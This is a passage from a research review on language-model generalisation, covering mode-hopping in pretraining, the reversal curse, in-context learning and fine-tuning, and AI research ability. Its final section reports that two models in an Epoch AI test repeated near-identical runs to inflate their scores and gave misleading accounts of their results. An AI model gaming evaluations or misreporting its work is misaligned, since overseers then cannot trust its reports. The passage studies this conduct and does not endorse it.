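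Another approach is to look for signs of unfamiliar input inside the model. *At the Edge of Understanding* uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into concepts people can interpret. Unusual prompts, including some with small typing errors, activated more irrelevant concepts. Such activations may show that a model is processing a prompt abnormally, but they cannot establish that the training data contained nothing similar.

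### Mode-hopping during pretraining

A few developers publish their models' training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses two such model families, OLMo3 and Apertus, to track how generalisation changes during pretraining. In each of its six tests, a shallow pattern and the intended rule lead to different answers.

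| Prompt | Question | Answer from the pattern | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with the labels swapped | Label a favourable review | Positive | Negative |
| Problems that all have the answer 83 | Solve −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Problems with the answers 1, 2 and 3, in order | 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Obviously true and obviously false claims | Is a day on Mercury longer than its year? | No | Yes |
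| No examples | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Facts about an unnamed historical figure | Who was this person's doctor? | None defined | The doctor's name |

Models switched back and forth between intended and unintended answers during training, rather than giving the intended ones steadily more often. On the test with answers in counting order, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. This swing took about 40 billion tokens, less than 2% of the training up to that point. In the test with an unnamed person, the same model could identify Hitler from facts about him roughly 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on further questions about him swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

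Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping and ruled out several simple explanations for it. The models' scores on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable, so the swings were not just measurement noise. The swings also appeared in the probabilities of the answers as well as in the number of correct ones. The models had received 9 to 90 times as much training as a standard formula recommends for their size, which rules out too little training as the cause. A single extra training step hardly changed the answers, even at a high learning rate, so instability from one step to the next was not the cause either. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

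Wen and colleagues propose that a model has limited capacity, so general circuits compete with shallow ones learned early in training, and the data in each stretch of training may determine which circuits dominate. To test the role of the data, they continued training an OLMo3 checkpoint on text from stretches that had favoured either pattern matching or the intended rule. Each selection kept the model's behaviour close to the one it was chosen to favour, while randomly chosen text again produced swings. This is good evidence that the data matter, although they call the experiment preliminary and used the same counting test to choose the text and to judge the result.

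The evidence for competing circuits is weaker. In May 2026, Wen and colleagues described the modes as "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits", but their September version uses the more cautious term "computations". They inferred the competition from the models' answers and did not isolate the circuits. A shift in the scores of two computations that are always present could also explain those answers. If a model always computes both the sum and the next number in the sequence, and the sum's score is 2 units higher, it gives the sum a probability of 88%. If training then lowers the sum's score by 4 units on every question, that probability drops to 12% and every answer changes, even though the model still computes both.

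On either account, it is risky to assume that a model has learned a single algorithm. OLMo3 looked like a pattern matcher when tested at 2.19 trillion training tokens, but it appeared to do the arithmetic 20 billion tokens earlier and later. A checkpoint's behavior also varies across tasks. When labels were swapped, a checkpoint's success on one set of film reviews correlated only moderately with its success on another (0.43), and hardly at all with its success at sorting texts by topic. Correlations were higher in larger models, which also gave the intended answer more often.

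The counting test fits the evidence view well. Answers of 1, 2 and 3 are consistent with both doing the arithmetic and counting up, so the model's choice between those rules depends on its bias from pretraining. That bias evidently does not just grow stronger with more data, even if, as Warstadt and colleagues found, models with far more pretraining are more likely to prefer grammar to surface features. The training text was in random order, so neighbouring stretches differed only by chance. If such differences can change the model's choice, the data as a whole cannot have favoured one rule very strongly. The swapped-label test fits the evidence view less well, because dozens of examples contradict the usual meaning of the labels, and a model that keeps to that meaning is ignoring evidence in the prompt.

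These swings also affect later training. Wen and colleagues compared OLMo3 checkpoints from 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens. They chose these because the earlier one did better on their tests. After the same further training in mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on a set of difficult science questions and the later one scored 29.8%. A study that starts from one released model might therefore have got a different result with a checkpoint from a few weeks earlier.

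### Facts that models learn in one direction

Even a very large body of text can present a fact in only one order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that this limits what a model learns. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne, so that the model would not have seen them in earlier training. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order.

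When the description came before the name in training, the model supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it supplied the description from the name 50% of the time and the name from the description 0% of the time. For those facts, a description made the correct name no more likely than a random one. Adding other facts in both orders to the training data did not help.

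The way these models are trained explains the direction of the failure. When a sentence begins with Hawthorne's name, each training step makes the title of the work more probable after the name. The model never has to predict the name from the title, so training doesn't strengthen the link in that direction. However, a reversal has to be a valid inference, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that the shorthand "A is B, so B is A" can mislead. "Dogs are mammals" implies that mammals include dogs, not that mammals are dogs.

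Berglund and colleagues also found that GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. They treat this result as tentative because they did not know what GPT-4 had trained on, and the model is now long out of date. But Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, give a reason to expect some such failures even in a model trained on the entire internet. Most facts are rare in text, so many may be stated in only one direction.

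The failure still occurs under controlled conditions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested a small transformer trained from scratch and Gemma-3 4B, a pretrained model from Google. The small transformer's training data stated 19,800 invented facts in both directions and only 200 in one. After ordinary next-token training, its accuracy on the 200 missing reversals was still near zero.

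Missing evidence probably doesn't explain this failure, because 99% of the facts showed that every relation can run both ways. A rule that makes 200 facts irreversible would also fit the data, but it would be an odd rule. By the definitions used here, the algorithm is therefore flawed. As in the experiment with rotated digits, the network learned the consequences of a symmetry for each training example but did not apply the symmetry to a new one.

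Other training methods do much better. Coda-Forno and colleagues raised accuracy on the 200 reversals to 99.5–100% by hiding parts of each fact and training models to restore them. On the invented celebrities, BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, reached 86.4% with this kind of training, and Gemma reached 45.0%. Accuracy fell to zero when training never hid the item the reversed question asks for, so the method appears to work by training the missing direction for each fact separately.

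Measurements inside the models support the same conclusion. The representation of a fact was no closer to that of its reverse than expected for separate memories, and a linear classifier found no distinctive operation for turning one into the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store two entries, though they cannot rule out a more complicated connection. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also found that models understood inverse relations but failed because of a bias towards the trained word order, and that training on both orders largely removed the failure.

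### The same facts in the prompt

Berglund and colleagues noticed that models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested this difference systematically with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They fine-tuned one copy of the model on a set of documents and put the same documents, or a large sample of them, into the prompt of a copy without that fine-tuning.

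The model answered reversed questions about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities almost perfectly when the documents were in its prompt, but its accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning on them. Each question had four possible names, so random guessing would have scored about 25%. The fine-tuned model scored lower because it always ranked names it had learned to produce during training above the others. This part of the failure fits the shortcut view and resembles the failure of the image classifiers whose scores fell for every class absent from fine-tuning.

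The model also did better on syllogisms such as "All glon are yomp; all troff are glon; so all troff are yomp" when the facts were in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. The difference was smaller for reversals of simple comparisons between invented things. In a larger set of connected facts about made-up animals and objects, fine-tuning alone gave some correct reversals, probably because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. When the documents gave only one fact about a category, the model did poorly with both prompting and fine-tuning.

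These comparisons are strong evidence against missing information as the main cause, since the prompt contained nothing that the fine-tuning data lacked. The model could make the inference but could not apply it to facts stored in its weights, which proponents of the pattern-matching view call a failure of reuse. Defenders of the evidence view can still answer that pretraining gives a model ample practice at reasoning about text in its prompt, and perhaps little at reversing facts it has only stored. That would explain where the bias came from, but the stored facts would still be complete.

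*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader explanation, arguing that training a neural network mostly stores what helps with the current task. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" learns to answer "Whom did Plato teach?" but not "Who taught Aristotle?", even if it has learned to answer similar questions about other people. By contrast, in experiments from the 1920s onwards, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored mazes containing food and water. When they later became hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right place, so they must have learned where the food and water were before they had any use for them.

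One proposed remedy is to give models a separate memory that brings the original text back into the prompt. In experiments, a system that always retrieved the relevant training example generalised better on many such tests. This setup favours the method, because a real system has to find the right document itself. In the study of Gemini, researchers instead had a model write out reversals and other inferences from the documents, then added these to the fine-tuning data. On many of the tests, fine-tuning on the enlarged set worked as well as or better than putting the documents in the prompt. Both remedies rely on inferences the model could already make and require no new facts about the world.

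Gemini 1.5 Flash is old by late-2026 standards, and Gemma-3 4B is small. The difference may well be larger or smaller in the strongest models, many of which can also search for documents or reason at length before they answer.

### New theorems and an unseen training method

By late 2026, AI models had proved major theorems that no one had proved before, so they could not have copied finished proofs from their training text.

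Such proofs refute the crude claim that language models can only repeat what they have read with small changes, but not the precise version of the pattern-matching view. Testing that version would require working out what trillions of training tokens cover. A defender can always suggest that each step of a new proof resembles a step in an old one, but this is also true of many human proofs, and it predicts nothing unless the defender can name a theorem that the models should be unable to prove.

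The proofs fit the evidence view easily, because a very large and varied body of text could give a model a good bias for mathematics. They support it only weakly, though, since it did not predict which theorems models would prove. The symmetry view explains little about the proofs, as nobody has identified a transformation that turns known theorems into them.

Success in mathematics is also compatible with the reversal curse. A model writing out a proof keeps its definitions and intermediate results in its context, where models combine facts most reliably, and it can use a proof checker to reject mistakes. When a model immediately answers a question about a stored fact, it has neither the intermediate steps in its context nor a checker for its answer.

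Results in AI research have been less impressive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. To avoid earlier exposure, the group chose a recent paper that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen. The paper presented a training method in which a model learns from its own mistakes, and the two models were asked to invent something as good. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

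GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but it also slowed training. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown, and they think Sol achieved this by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs, which let lucky variation raise their scores, and both gave misleading accounts of their results.

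Missing knowledge of the method was at most part of the models' problem. Epoch AI could check this because newer models had probably trained on the paper. GPT-6 Astra, which showed signs of having memorised the paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but it still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method and gave up after several poor results. Fable 5 also fell short, even with the paper in its prompt. Owen and Bye conclude that both coming up with ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks.

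The repeated runs look like a shortcut, since they raised the measured score without improving the method. But the models' own notes acknowledge this, so the runs were not a case of mistaking luck for progress. The test does not show whether the rest of the failure came from poor reuse of stored knowledge, as the pattern-matching view would suggest, or from ordinary difficulty with long experiments. It also covers only one human method, and its result may soon be out of date. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to such work are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.
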